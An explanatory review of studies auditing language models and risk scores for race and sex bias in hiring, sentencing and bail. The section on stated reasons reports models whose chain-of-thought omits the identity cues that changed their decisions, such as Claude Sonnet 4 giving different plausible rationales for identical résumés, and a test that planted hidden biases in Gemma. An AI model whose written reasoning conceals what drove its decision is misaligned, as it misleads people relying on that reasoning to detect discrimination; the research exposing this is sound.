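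Most matched-application tests use short, plain prompts, unlike the instructions an employer would write. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether the results hold with more realistic prompts. They used up to 120 real résumés from IT workers and changed the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or white man or woman. In the simple prompt, they asked whether to interview the candidate for an IT job. In a more realistic one, they added the company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from Meta's careers page. In some prompts, they also stated that the company could interview only a few of more than 200 applicants and should accept roughly the top 10%.

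Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias:

- a reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a ban on discrimination for or against any group, with a warning about legal consequences
- advice to check job requirements for hidden assumptions
- a three-paragraph statement about judging each candidate on merit.

The next table gives the results for commercial models, averaged over these four instructions. The gaps are in percentage points and favour Black candidates over white ones and women over men, unless marked otherwise.

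| Prompt | Model | Share advanced | Black candidates favoured by | Women favoured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, one-word answer | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 75% | 1.1 | 3.8 |
| Meta details, one-word answer | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68% | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 8.4 | 2.6 |
| | GPT-4o | 59% | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| Meta details, brief reasoning first | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 2.4 | 0.2 (men) |
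| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| | GPT-4o | 80% | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Meta details, brief reasoning, top 10% rule | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62% | 7.8 | 3.3 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47% | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 20% | 4.6 | 7.8 |

Karvonen and Marks conclude that brief reasoning removed the racial gap and that the top 10% rule brought it back. Their raw results support this clearly only for Gemini. GPT-4o still had a racial gap of 3.8 points when it reasoned first, and the rule hardly changed it. The Claude results are inconclusive because the tests with reasoning used an older model. GPT-4o is also an exception to the claim that the models were nearly unbiased under the simple prompt, since it already favoured women by 3.8 points.

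The table shows the racial gaps for four open models, which gave one-word answers to a somewhat different set of prompts. "GM" stands for General Motors, whose careers page supplied the company details in one test.

| Model | Simple prompt | Meta details | GM details and top 10% rule | Meta details, college as the only cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.7 (white) | 10.3 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
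| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | 5.7 | 7.6 |

Mistral's racial gap was twice as large when the prompt included Meta's details as when it included General Motors' details and the top 10% rule. For Gemma 2, the gap with Meta's details was less than half as large. An employer therefore can't assume that a model that passes with one prompt will pass with another.

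None of the four instructions reliably prevented the gaps. With Meta's details, Mistral's racial gap was 4 points under the ban on discrimination in either direction, compared with 13 to 15 under the other three instructions. But under the same ban, Gemini's gap was 11 points, about twice as large as under two of the others. Karvonen and Marks did not report results for a realistic prompt without any such instruction, so the experiment does not show whether the instructions reduced the bias.

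The commercial models' gaps in favour of Black candidates and women stayed about the same when the researchers deleted the text from Meta's careers page that praises a broad range of perspectives. That text might have encouraged the models to favour these groups. Details from the software company Palantir also produced gaps in the same direction.

The share of candidates a model accepts may better explain why its racial gap varies between tests. Gemini's gap was under 1 point in the two tests where it accepted at least 80% of candidates, and 7 to 8 points in the two where it accepted about half. A model that accepts nearly everyone has few borderline candidates, so a name can change few decisions. Among the open models, the two with the largest gaps under Meta's details also had the largest drops in acceptance rate. Acceptance rates can't fully explain the gaps, because GPT-4o accepted a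 larger share of candidates when it reasoned about Meta's details than under the simple prompt, but had a larger racial gap. If this explanation is mostly right, simple tests make models look fairer than they would be in use, since few employers can interview 80% of their applicants.

The last column of the table comes from résumés without identifying names, to which Karvonen and Marks added only membership of a college's alumni technology network. All four models favoured members from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, over those from Georgetown and Emory, which are predominantly white. Race was probably the main reason, because the gap mostly disappeared when the researchers edited out the models' internal signal for race, which they had identified from a separate set of examples. College names also suggest prestige and region, so these may have contributed.

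Context can disadvantage minority candidates as well as favour them. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* compared job advertisements that welcomed applicants from all backgrounds with ones that asked for "seamless cultural fit" and a "polished professional style". The second kind substantially lowered the scores that six small open models gave non-white candidates. The prompts stated each candidate's race and asked how well the job suited the person, so a low score could partly be a prediction that the candidate would feel unwelcome.

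The type of cue seems to matter too. Models favoured candidates whose name or college suggested they were Black, but gave worse ratings to writers of African American English. One possible reason is that post-training teaches models to be careful when race is easy to recognise, while dialect also changes how educated or articulate the writer seems. This explanation is still a guess, because the studies used mostly different models and tasks.

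### What the stated reasons leave out

Employers may not be able to catch discrimination by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. Karvonen and Marks examined this reasoning in the tests where GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had significant gaps, and found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason. They searched the reasoning for relevant keywords and also had GPT-4o review it.

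The researchers then tested Claude Sonnet 4, which was trained to reason at greater length. Under a slightly less strict selection rule, its interview rate was 10 to 11 percentage points higher for Black candidates and for women. For 63 résumés, its decision changed when the candidate's identity was changed, yet identity never appeared as a factor in its stated reasoning.

In one case, Claude read the same résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. For both, it noted about 20 years of IT experience, an engineering degree, a mostly military background and a résumé format that needed work. It decided that Williams's skills would transfer to a private company and recommended an interview. It rejected Baker, citing his military background and the format. Either explanation would seem reasonable to someone who read only one of them.

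Some of the 63 decisions may have changed by chance, because a model can reason differently each time it reads a résumé. But random changes would favor each group about equally often, so they can't explain a 10-point gap. Identity must have changed many of the decisions, though nobody can tell which ones.

Searching a model's written recommendations for stereotyped language can also miss gender differences in its salary estimates. In the experiment by Keita and colleagues, male names, titles and pronouns raised three models' salary estimates but had no detectable effect on how often those models used words about warmth or assertiveness in their recommendations.

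Asking models for reasons also doesn't reliably make their decisions fairer. Tan and colleagues asked the models to explain themselves in two or three sentences before each choice or score. The average gap between the groups that did best and worst rose slightly in both tests, from about 6.5 to 7.2 points. In the direct choices, the gap shrank for nine models and grew for nine. In the scoring test, it shrank for eight and grew for ten. These results are consistent with no general effect, although Tan and colleagues warn in their summary that explanations may amplify bias.

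### Searching for unverbalized biases

All of these experiments test factors that the researchers thought of in advance. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built a program that looks for unverbalized biases, factors that change a model's decisions but that its written reasoning does not cite. For hiring, they used 1,336 résumés paired with a job description for a software engineer. The search works as follows:

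1. **Propose factors.** The program sorts the résumés into ten groups of similar ones and shows three from each group to a language model. That model lists factors that might affect a decision, such as the candidate's gender or ability to speak Spanish. It doesn't see the decisions of the model under test.
2. **Edit the résumés.** For each factor, a language model writes one version of a résumé that strengthens it and one that weakens or removes it, for example by changing "he/him" to "she/her". Another model checks whether the edits changed anything else. This check removed 42% of the proposed factors.
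3. **Discard factors that the model cites.** The program drops a factor if the model under test gives it as a reason in more than 30% of its answers to the original résumés. A statement that the factor is irrelevant counts as citing it, but simply repeating a line from the résumé does not.
4. **Test pairs.** The program starts with about 200 résumés and doubles the number at each stage. It applies McNemar's test to the discordant pairs and drops any factor that the model cites in more than 30% of them.
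5. **Correct for multiple tests.** To limit false alarms, the program divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of factors. With 50 factors, each would have to reach 0.1%. The limit is far stricter at earlier stages, at about three in a million once the program has tested half of the résumés. The program stops early on clear results and abandons factors that have almost no chance of reaching significance, which saves about a third of the cost.

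The researchers ran the search on seven models from 2025. The table shows the unverbalized biases that the search found in hiring, in percentage points. A range means that several edits for the same trait, such as changing the pronouns and changing the first name, each produced a significant gap.

| Model | Women favoured by | Black candidates favoured by |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | None found | 3.3 |
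| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | None found |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | None found |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8–3.0 | 2.8–3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None found | 2.7–3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1–3.7 | 3.5–5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 | 3.0–3.7 |

QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, also advanced candidates 4.0 points more often if they spoke Spanish, although the job description did not mention languages. A follow-up test suggested that it was responding partly to ethnicity or culture and not just to a second language. A standard audit by race and sex would not have included this factor.

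To test their method, Arcuschin and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour or penalise certain loan applicants without saying so. The method found 34 of the 40 planted biases and got the direction right each time. In a second set, they told the model to state its biases openly, and the method correctly discarded all 40.

The gaps of about 3 to 5 points are smaller than many that Karvonen and Marks found with one-word answers. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute this to the written reasoning and describe their estimates as lower bounds, because strict thresholds hide smaller biases. That is true of the number of biases but doubtful for their size, because a search that reports only significant results tends to overestimate the biases it finds, as small audits do. Across hiring, loans and university admissions, a third of the reported biases had 95% confidence intervals that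 included zero.

"None found" also does not mean that a model treated the groups equally, because the program discards a gap if the model cites the trait. In the clearest case, Grok cited one race-related factor in 67.5% of its original answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Grok sometimes mentioned a candidate's background only to call it irrelevant, and the program still counted that as a citation. A model that often comments on race can therefore end up with fewer reported biases than one that rarely mentions it.

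The program can make the opposite error when a model cites a proxy. If the model praises a candidate's work for a cultural society, for example, the program may not recognise the reference to ethnicity.

The search also can't find a factor that the first language model doesn't generate. Because it changes one factor at a time, it could miss a bias that affects only people with a combination of traits, such as older Black women. It doesn't separate legitimate reasons to hire someone from illegitimate ones, so a person still has to decide which results amount to discrimination. The hiring test covered only one job, so it doesn't show whether the models would also favour women who apply to be nurses or chief executives.

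## Tests of language models as sentencing judges

The best-documented AI tool for recommending sentences is a Malaysian system that is not a language model. A court in the state of Sabah first used it in February 2020, in drug cases. According to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *AI in Malaysian Criminal Justice* (2026), the judge enters facts such as the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, and the system recommends a sentencing range based on comparable past cases in Sabah and neighbouring Sarawak. In July 2021, the judiciary announced that it would extend the tool in phases to lower courts in Peninsular Malaysia, so those courts receive recommendations based on past sentences in Sabah and Sarawak.

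GovInsider's *How courts in Sabah and Sarawak are sentencing* also lists gender among the inputs. If gender or nationality changes the recommendation, that is disparate treatment. Employment and marital status could act as proxies for other traits. The list doesn't show how much weight each input has.

The tool's recommendations aren't binding. BusinessLIVE's *Robojudges push alarm buttons in Malaysia* (2022) cites a Malaysian think tank's finding that judges followed the tool in a third of cases. In one 2020 case, the tool recommended 10 months for possession of 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The magistrate imposed 12 months, and a higher court reduced the sentence without explanation. In a 2025 appeal, the court upheld the tool's recommendation of 10 months for seven times as much methamphetamine. The two defendants may have differed in other ways.

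Other countries are at earlier stages or use AI for different work. *Governing adjudication with AI* (Oh, 2026) reports that South Korea's Supreme Court adopted a plan in December 2025 that includes improving the sentencing system and assessing recidivism. Lawfare describes a Chinese court where judges use language models to write full opinions in civil and commercial cases. India will not let AI judge cases despite a backlog of more than 56 million, according to the blog post *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (rawveg, 2026). Malaysia has no rules specific to AI in criminal proceedings.

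The evidence on language models as sentencing judges therefore comes from laboratory tests.

### Changing one fact in a real case

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such test. It starts with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and a list of 65 factors that should not affect the sentence. Twenty-five concern the defendant, the victim or the circumstances of the crime, such as the defendant's sex, the victim's ethnicity and the time of day. The other 40 concern the procedure and the people who run it, such as the level of the court, the judge's age and whether the trial was broadcast online.

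For each trait, the researchers wrote short statements such as "Defendant is male" and "Defendant is female", and swapped them without changing the rest of the case. This produced 177,100 versions. They left out cases in which the law makes a trait relevant, such as a defendant's occupation in a bribery case. Each model received one version at a time and was told to act as a judge proficient in Chinese law and to return a verdict and a sentence in months, without explanation.

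The 16 models date from January 2024 to January 2025 and include Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek V3. Most are small or medium-sized and do not reason before they answer. Hu and colleagues used three measures:

- **Inconsistency** is the share of cases in which the sentence changes when the trait changes, in either direction.
- **Bias** is a consistent shift in one direction. The researchers estimated it with a regression that compares versions of the same case, with the logarithm of the sentence as the outcome. A coefficient of 0.10 means a sentence about 10% longer.
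- **Unequal error** (they call it "imbalanced inaccuracy") means that the model's sentences are further from the real judge's sentence for one group than for another.

The main results come from 15 models run at a temperature of 0, which makes answers least random. Changing a trait altered the sentence in 7.5% of cases for the most consistent model and 59% for the least consistent. The median across models was 17%.

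To test for bias, the researchers made 96 comparisons per model at a 10% significance threshold, so chance alone should produce about ten significant results for each model. The models had between 12 and 39 traits with a significant effect, and only the lowest count was consistent with chance. Fourteen of the 15 models also showed significant unequal error.

The table shows the coefficients for the defendant's sex and ethnicity, converted into percentages. It covers the ten models for which the paper's appendix lists a significant effect of either trait, and n.s. means the appendix lists no significant effect.

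| Model | Women's sentences compared with men's | Ethnic minorities' sentences compared with Han Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4 | 2.8% shorter | 1.7% longer |
| GLM 4 Flash | 5.7% longer | 8.7% shorter |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.4% shorter | n.s. |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.0% longer | 10.4% shorter |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11.4% longer | 11.8% shorter |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 4.2% longer | 5.5% shorter |
| Phi 4 | 3.0% shorter | n.s. |
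| Mistral Nemo | 8.1% longer | 13.1% shorter |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 7.5% longer | 12.7% shorter |
| LFM 7B | n.s. | 3.9% longer |

The largest effects in the table would change a five-year sentence by about 7 months for women and 8 for ethnic minorities. In Hu and colleagues' appendix, six of the nine models with a significant sex effect gave women longer sentences. Those results don't support the paper's statement that models generally treated women more leniently where sex mattered, as human judges tend to.

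Those same six models gave ethnic minorities shorter sentences. Six models from five developers are unlikely to share this combination of prejudices by coincidence, so something in the set-up, such as the wording of the inserted text, may have contributed.

Eight models also gave sentences about 2% to 8% longer when the victim belonged to an ethnic minority. Most of the models that responded to the defendant's wealth were more lenient, by up to 12%, towards a defendant with no savings than towards one with a million yuan.

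Some procedural effects are harder to explain as ordinary prejudice. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave sentences 12% longer when the judge had no savings, while LFM 7B gave sentences 40% shorter. Eleven models were about 2% to 10% harsher when a high court heard the case rather than a primary court. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model may treat the court as a sign of the crime's seriousness, even though the facts are identical.

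Hu and colleagues found no sign that newer or larger models were fairer, but the models they tested were all released within about a year of each other and are now old.

### When identical facts get different sentences

Inconsistency is unfair in itself, since two people who did the same thing should not get different sentences by luck. It also makes discrimination harder to measure. Suppose a model gives 24 months for the same burglary half the time and 36 months the other half, whoever the defendant is. An auditor who requests one sentence for a man and one for a woman will see a 12-month gap half the time. Even with ten pairs, the average gap will typically be about 2 months either way, although the model does not discriminate.

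Now suppose the model adds 2 months to every woman's sentence, so that women get 26 or 38 months instead of 24 or 36. The woman will still get the shorter sentence in a quarter of pairs (26 months against the man's 36), so ten pairs are too few to tell this model from the fair one.

By the calculation used for hiring audits, an 80% chance of detecting the 2-month gap requires about 140 pairs. Each sentence typically varies by 6 months around its average, so the difference between two sentences varies by 6 × √2, or about 8.5 months. The gap has to equal 2.8 standard errors, which takes (2.8 × 8.5 ÷ 2)² pairs. If the model always gave the same answer to the same facts, one pair would be enough to show the gap.

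The results in *LLMs on Trial* fit this pattern. LFM 40B, the model whose bias was consistent with chance, was also the most inconsistent. When the researchers raised the temperature to 1, inconsistency rose to between 28% and 84%, and fewer traits had a statistically significant effect. An employer or court that made a model more random would therefore make it look fairer in an audit of the same size, without removing any bias.

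The inconsistency figures also combine sentence changes caused by the trait with random ones. Separating them requires a control in which the model gets exactly the same text twice. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, cite a 2025 study by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme that did this with legal disputes. Even at a temperature of 0, some models changed their answer about who should win in up to half of the cases.

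### Evidence from US law

Tests of language models on criminal cases outside China have mostly varied something other than race, sex or nationality. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) studied the effects of sympathy for victims and of prestigious jobs, employers and credentials. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (2026) varied the order in which GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 received information about six criminal cases. The death-penalty task by Hofmann and colleagues varied race only indirectly, through dialect.

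The closest recent test under US law, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), concerns juries. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 disputed criminal cases, and a practising lawyer reviewed them. Each case had two possible defendants, one who fitted a common stereotype and one who contradicted it. Twenty models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played 12 jurors with political views from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. They chose a verdict from a list of charges that an expert had rated for severity from 0 (not guilty) to 15.

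The simulated jurors were generally more lenient towards defendants whose background suited the juror's politics. For example, a background that appeals to liberals helped the defendant with liberal jurors and hurt the defendant with conservative ones. In most models, this match also predicted whether the defendant's personal statement would help, more reliably than the statement's emotional force or remorse did.

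This is weak evidence of racial discrimination by the models themselves. Wu changed several features of a defendant's background together, so the effect of race alone is unknown. The prompts also told the models whose views to imitate, and an accurate imitation of someone may include favouring people like them. Some of the changes in verdict may also be random. After hearing the defendant's statement, the jurors played by GPT-5.5 switched to a less severe verdict 8.8% of the time and a more severe one 9.0% of the time, which is roughly what random changes would produce.

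### Sympathy and the letter of the law

Two experiments by Posner and Saran had more favourable results. In the first, reported in *Judge AI* (2026), they gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. The materials also included a precedent that supported either upholding or reversing the conviction. Neither the defendant's character nor his nationality was legally relevant.

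The human judges tended to favour the sympathetic defendant and gave the precedent little weight. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had done in the same experiment. Tests of many other models largely confirmed this.

*Silicon Formalism* does the same with GPT-5, using an experiment about an ordinary car accident that had earlier been run on 61 federal judges. They had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applied. Kansas caps damages for pain and suffering at $250,000, so the choice determined whether the injured passenger could recover the full $750,000. The researchers varied which side was more sympathetic by changing details such as whether someone was a paramedic or a drug dealer. These changes did not sway GPT-5 or the judges, but GPT-5 chose the legally correct state's law every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro also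 made no errors, and some older models did slightly worse than the judges.

These results are compatible with *LLMs on Trial* because the tasks differ. In each of Posner and Saran's cases, the model chose between two options, and the researchers could derive the answer from the law. If the law clearly favours one option, a small preference for one party won't change the result. A sentencing judge usually chooses a number within a wide range, so a preference too weak to reverse a ruling could still add several months to a sentence. GPT-5 is also much newer than the models Hu and colleagues tested, so some of the difference in results may reflect progress. Testing current models on sentence length would help to show whether it does.

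Posner and Saran also doubt that following the letter of the law is always better. Judges may depart from it to reach a fair result, and some rules are written to allow this.

### What a written case leaves out

A sentencing judge sees the defendant, hears the lawyers and can ask questions. The models received only text, which in *LLMs on Trial* came from judgments. As Wu points out, judges write judgments after deciding the case, so they select the facts to support the outcome. Doubts that a lawyer might have raised at the hearing are often missing, and a defendant's race or sex may have the most influence when such doubts exist.

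There is also no correct sentence to score a model against. Hu and colleagues compared the models' sentences with the real judge's and found an average error of 65 months. As a percentage of the real sentence, the error averaged 219%. A sentence can be at most 100% shorter than the judge's, so some of the models' sentences must have been much longer.

This affects the measure of unequal error. Suppose the real sentence was 36 months, and a model gives 72 months to a Han defendant and 64 to an otherwise identical minority defendant. The errors are 36 and 28 months, so the model appears more accurate for minorities because it is too harsh on everyone and slightly less harsh on them. If it had given 40 and 32 months, both errors would be 4 months and the measure would show no difference, although the gap between the defendants would still be 8 months.

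Hu and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more biases, and suggested that models pick up prejudice as they learn to predict judges' decisions. That is plausible, but accuracy in this study means agreement with judges who may discriminate. Matched pairs avoid this problem because they reveal unequal treatment without reference to real sentences, but they can't show whether one defendant's sentence was too long or the other's too short.

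## What judges do with risk scores

A risk score changes the gap between groups only to the extent that judges act on it. Suppose a score recommends release for 80 of 100 Black defendants and 80 of 100 white ones, in a court that used to release 50 of each. Judges follow the recommendation for 60 of the white defendants and 40 of the Black ones, and detain everyone else. The court now has a 20-point gap in release rates, even though the score recommended release equally often for both groups.

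A skewed score can also narrow a gap. If judges used to release 70 of 100 white defendants and 50 of 100 Black ones, and they adopt a score that recommends release for 70 and 60, the gap falls from 20 points to 10. In general, a group's release rate is

s × f + (1 − s) × h

where s is the share of the group that the score recommends for release, f is how often judges follow that recommendation, and h is how often they release someone without it. An audit of the formula measures only s.

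To measure a score's effect on disparity, researchers need to compare what judges decided with and without it. Estimating what would have happened if judges had always followed the score helps separate the formula's effect from the judges'. Few studies have all three sets of outcomes, although Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) lists 27 US states that use or allow some form of risk assessment at sentencing.

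### Sentencing scores in Virginia

The best evidence on sentencing comes from Virginia, which added two risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s and let judges disregard both. One covered nonviolent felonies such as drug offences, larceny and fraud, and a low score led to a recommendation against jail or prison. The other covered sex offences, and a high score raised the top of the recommended sentencing range.

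Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, tested whether risk-score recommendations influenced judges. They compared nonviolent offenders just below and just above the cutoff for low-risk status, who had nearly the same risk but different recommendations. Those who barely qualified as low-risk were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who barely missed, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendations therefore affected sentencing, but fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion avoided jail or prison.

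Stevenson and Doleac estimated the overall effect using about 65,000 felony cases from the two years before and the two years after the change. They compared the trend in incarceration for offences that the nonviolent score covered with the trend for offences that neither score covered, so that a rise or fall common to both would not be attributed to the score. Before the change, 79% of eligible defendants went to jail or prison. The estimated effect of the score was an increase of 1 percentage point, which is not statistically significant. Judges seem to have moved jail and prison time from people with low scores to people with high ones without reducing the total.

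Stevenson and Doleac found that Black defendants had substantially higher risk scores than others, even after accounting for the sentence that the guidelines recommended. Despite this difference, they found no evidence that the score widened the racial gap in sentencing across the state. Their explanation is that judges were already sentencing Black defendants more harshly, so higher scores did not necessarily widen the gap.

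This finding is less reassuring for sentence length than for incarceration. When the analysis covers six years, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 6% relative to other defendants', with a margin of error from 2% shorter to 15% longer. That range includes an increase as large as the entire 13.4% gap between Black and white men's federal sentences. The racial gap did widen in the courts where a low-risk rating affected judges most, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges gave them longer sentences than white defendants with the same score.

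The appendix also shows how judges departed from the score. The table covers people sentenced in its first two years.

| Group | Sentence compared with others who had the same score | Same score and same guideline sentence | Same score, guideline sentence and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 27% longer | 15% longer | 12% longer |
| Women | 17% shorter | 11% shorter | 12% shorter |
| Young defendants | 25% shorter | 24% shorter | 23% shorter |

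Judges also sentenced Black defendants more harshly without the score, so the score did not cause the 12% difference. But the difference does show that defendants with the same score don't always get the same sentence. As with the federal sentencing figures, facts missing from the data could explain part of the difference.

Judges departed furthest from the score's recommendations in favour of young defendants. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so the score rated people under 23 as risky. Courts, however, have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because they consider young people less to blame. After courts adopted the score, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants', and their sentences grew by 12%. Stevenson and Doleac estimated that full compliance would have produced increases of 15 percentage points and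 53%, so judges spared young defendants about three-quarters of the recommended increase in incarceration.

This leniency also helps explain why the score did not detectably reduce crime, since a court that won't imprison teenagers can't gain much from learning that they often reoffend. The score was also a weak predictor, with an AUC of 0.58, although the researchers' own more complex formula reached only 0.59. Judges appeared to use the score less over time.

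In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that if judges had strictly followed the risk scores, incarceration would have fallen but young people would have received longer sentences. The estimated fall in incarceration depends on what sentence low-risk people are assumed to receive. Incarceration fell by 7 to 19 points in three of the appendix's four alternative simulations, but rose by 5 points in the other. The 2019 version reports that strictly following the scores might have slightly increased racial disparity, but this result did not hold up in every version of the analysis.

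The score for sex offenders could only raise the recommended maximum sentence, and people just above the cutoff got sentences 34% longer than people just below it. Yet sentences for sex offences fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political cover for leniency, because they could point to the score if the person committed another serious crime.

### Bail recommendations in Kentucky

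A change in Kentucky's bail system made it possible to test the idea of political cover. The state's pretrial score was based on twelve questions. A pending case added 7 points, while a history of drug or alcohol abuse and the lack of a verified local address for the past year added 2 each (McKay 2025, *Who decides?*). Totals of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Within 24 hours of booking, a court officer phoned a judge and described the case, and the judge set bail in a few minutes. The officer could tell the judge the risk level but not the points.

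In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges not require money for the release of anyone at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, and the formula for calculating risk scores stayed the same. A judge who disagreed had to give a reason, but a couple of words, such as "flight risk", were enough.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) found that the recommendation made bail without money about 15 percentage points more common for low- and moderate-risk defendants, up from 31%. High-risk defendants saw no similar change. Judges could already learn the risk level without the recommendation, which suggests that recommendations do more than convey information.

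The law also required judges to consider the risk level, so some might have been hearing it for the first time. A revised version, Albright (2025), accounts for this by examining the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changed but the recommendation did not. Crossing that cutoff changed the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which implies that judges were already using the label in about 80% of cases. Even after adjusting for the other 20%, Albright finds that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for people near the high-risk cutoff. Albright thinks judges became more lenient because the legislature would now share the blame for a mistake. The results fit this explanation but don't measure judges' motives directly.

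In the 2024 version, which covers about 142,000 cases, the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, the rate was about 10 percentage points higher for white defendants.

Black defendants had higher average scores (6.4, against 5.3 for white defendants), so even if judges had followed the recommendation every time, Black defendants overall would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get lenient bail. The actual gap was 9.3 points, so almost two-thirds of it came from judges' discretion.

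Most of the racial difference in the law's effect came from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges treating Black and white defendants differently. When Albright allowed each judge to have a separate response to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, under 5% of defendants are Black, while in a few the share is above 30%. Judges with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, for defendants of both races. For each 10-point increase in the Black share of a judge's defendants, the response was about 4 points smaller.

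An invented example shows how this creates a statewide gap. One judge sees 950 white and 50 Black defendants and raises the rate of lenient bail from 30% to 50% for both groups. Another sees 650 white and 350 Black defendants and raises it from 30% to 40% for both. Across the two courts, the rate is now 46% for white defendants and 41% for Black defendants, although neither judge has treated anyone differently because of race. In hiring terms, this is closer to disparate impact than to disparate treatment. Reviewing each judge's decisions separately would not reveal the gap.

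Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may expect less political protection from a recommendation, but this is still a guess. Judges may also interpret the same risk label differently depending on the defendant's race. The Intercept (2020) described a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges more often overrode a moderate score to set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Albright's later analysis suggests that this explains at most a small part of the wider gap. The 2025 version omits the analysis by race, so the racial results come only from the earlier draft.

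The reform also freed fewer people than you would expect from the bail figures. According to Stevenson and Doleac (2018), releasing every low- and moderate-risk defendant would have raised their release rate by 37 percentage points, but the rate rose by only 4, from 63% to 67%. Many defendants who no longer had to pay bail would presumably have paid it and gone home anyway. The Intercept reported that more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by early 2016.

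### Experiments with judges

The Virginia and Kentucky studies rely on changes in the law, and other things may have changed at the same time. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem, though it covered bail decisions, not sentencing. Researchers showed a judge the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial score that adds up points for nine risk factors, in randomly chosen cases. The early results showed little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on racial differences in them. The score may have made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky, which would widen an existing gap between the sexes. These results come from preliminary data in a single county, so they don't rule out a modest effect on racial differences.

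For sentencing, the nearest equivalent is an experiment by Skeem, Scurich and Monahan, cited by Albright, in which judges read written case descriptions. The same risk information made them less likely to incarcerate a relatively rich defendant and more likely to incarcerate a relatively poor one. One possible explanation is that judges see poverty as a reason for sympathy until a risk score leads them to see it as a sign of danger. The judges had no defendant in front of them and no voters to answer to, so the experiment is better evidence that a score's effect can differ by social class than of how large that difference is in court.

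Interviews suggest that judges' use of scores varies even more than the statistics show. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 judges and other officials in Pennsylvania, where critics had warned that a new sentencing score would worsen racial bias. Judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and some called it "useless" or "a waste of time". A score that judges ignore can't widen racial gaps in sentencing, but it also can't lead to the alternatives to prison that its supporters promised.

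Other judges cite risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found this in interviews about pretrial hearings with judges in four large US criminal courts. The judges did so partly to cope with heavy caseloads and public scrutiny. If judges cite high scores but ignore low ones, the tool can hurt defendants but will rarely help them, and it will hurt groups with higher average scores more often.

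### Human discretion with a warning

Courts mostly rely on the judge to correct a score's faults. The leading American case on risk scores in sentencing is *State v. Loomis* (2016). A Wisconsin judge mentioned Eric Loomis's high COMPAS scores when refusing him probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not properly challenge a secret formula, and that COMPAS should not have taken his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected both arguments and upheld the sentence. It allowed COMPAS to consider sex because doing so made the score more accurate.

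But the court did impose conditions. A judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence on their own. Any report that contains the score must also include a written warning. Among other things, the warning has to state that:

- the company keeps the formula secret
- scores rely on data about groups and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual
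- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates minority offenders as high-risk disproportionately often
- nobody had yet completed a validation study on Wisconsin's own population.

None of the studies in Virginia, Kentucky or Dane County tested a warning of this kind, and there seems to be no field evidence that such a warning changes sentences or reduces disparity. A trial would be simple to design, since a court could include or omit the warning at random, as Dane County did with the score.

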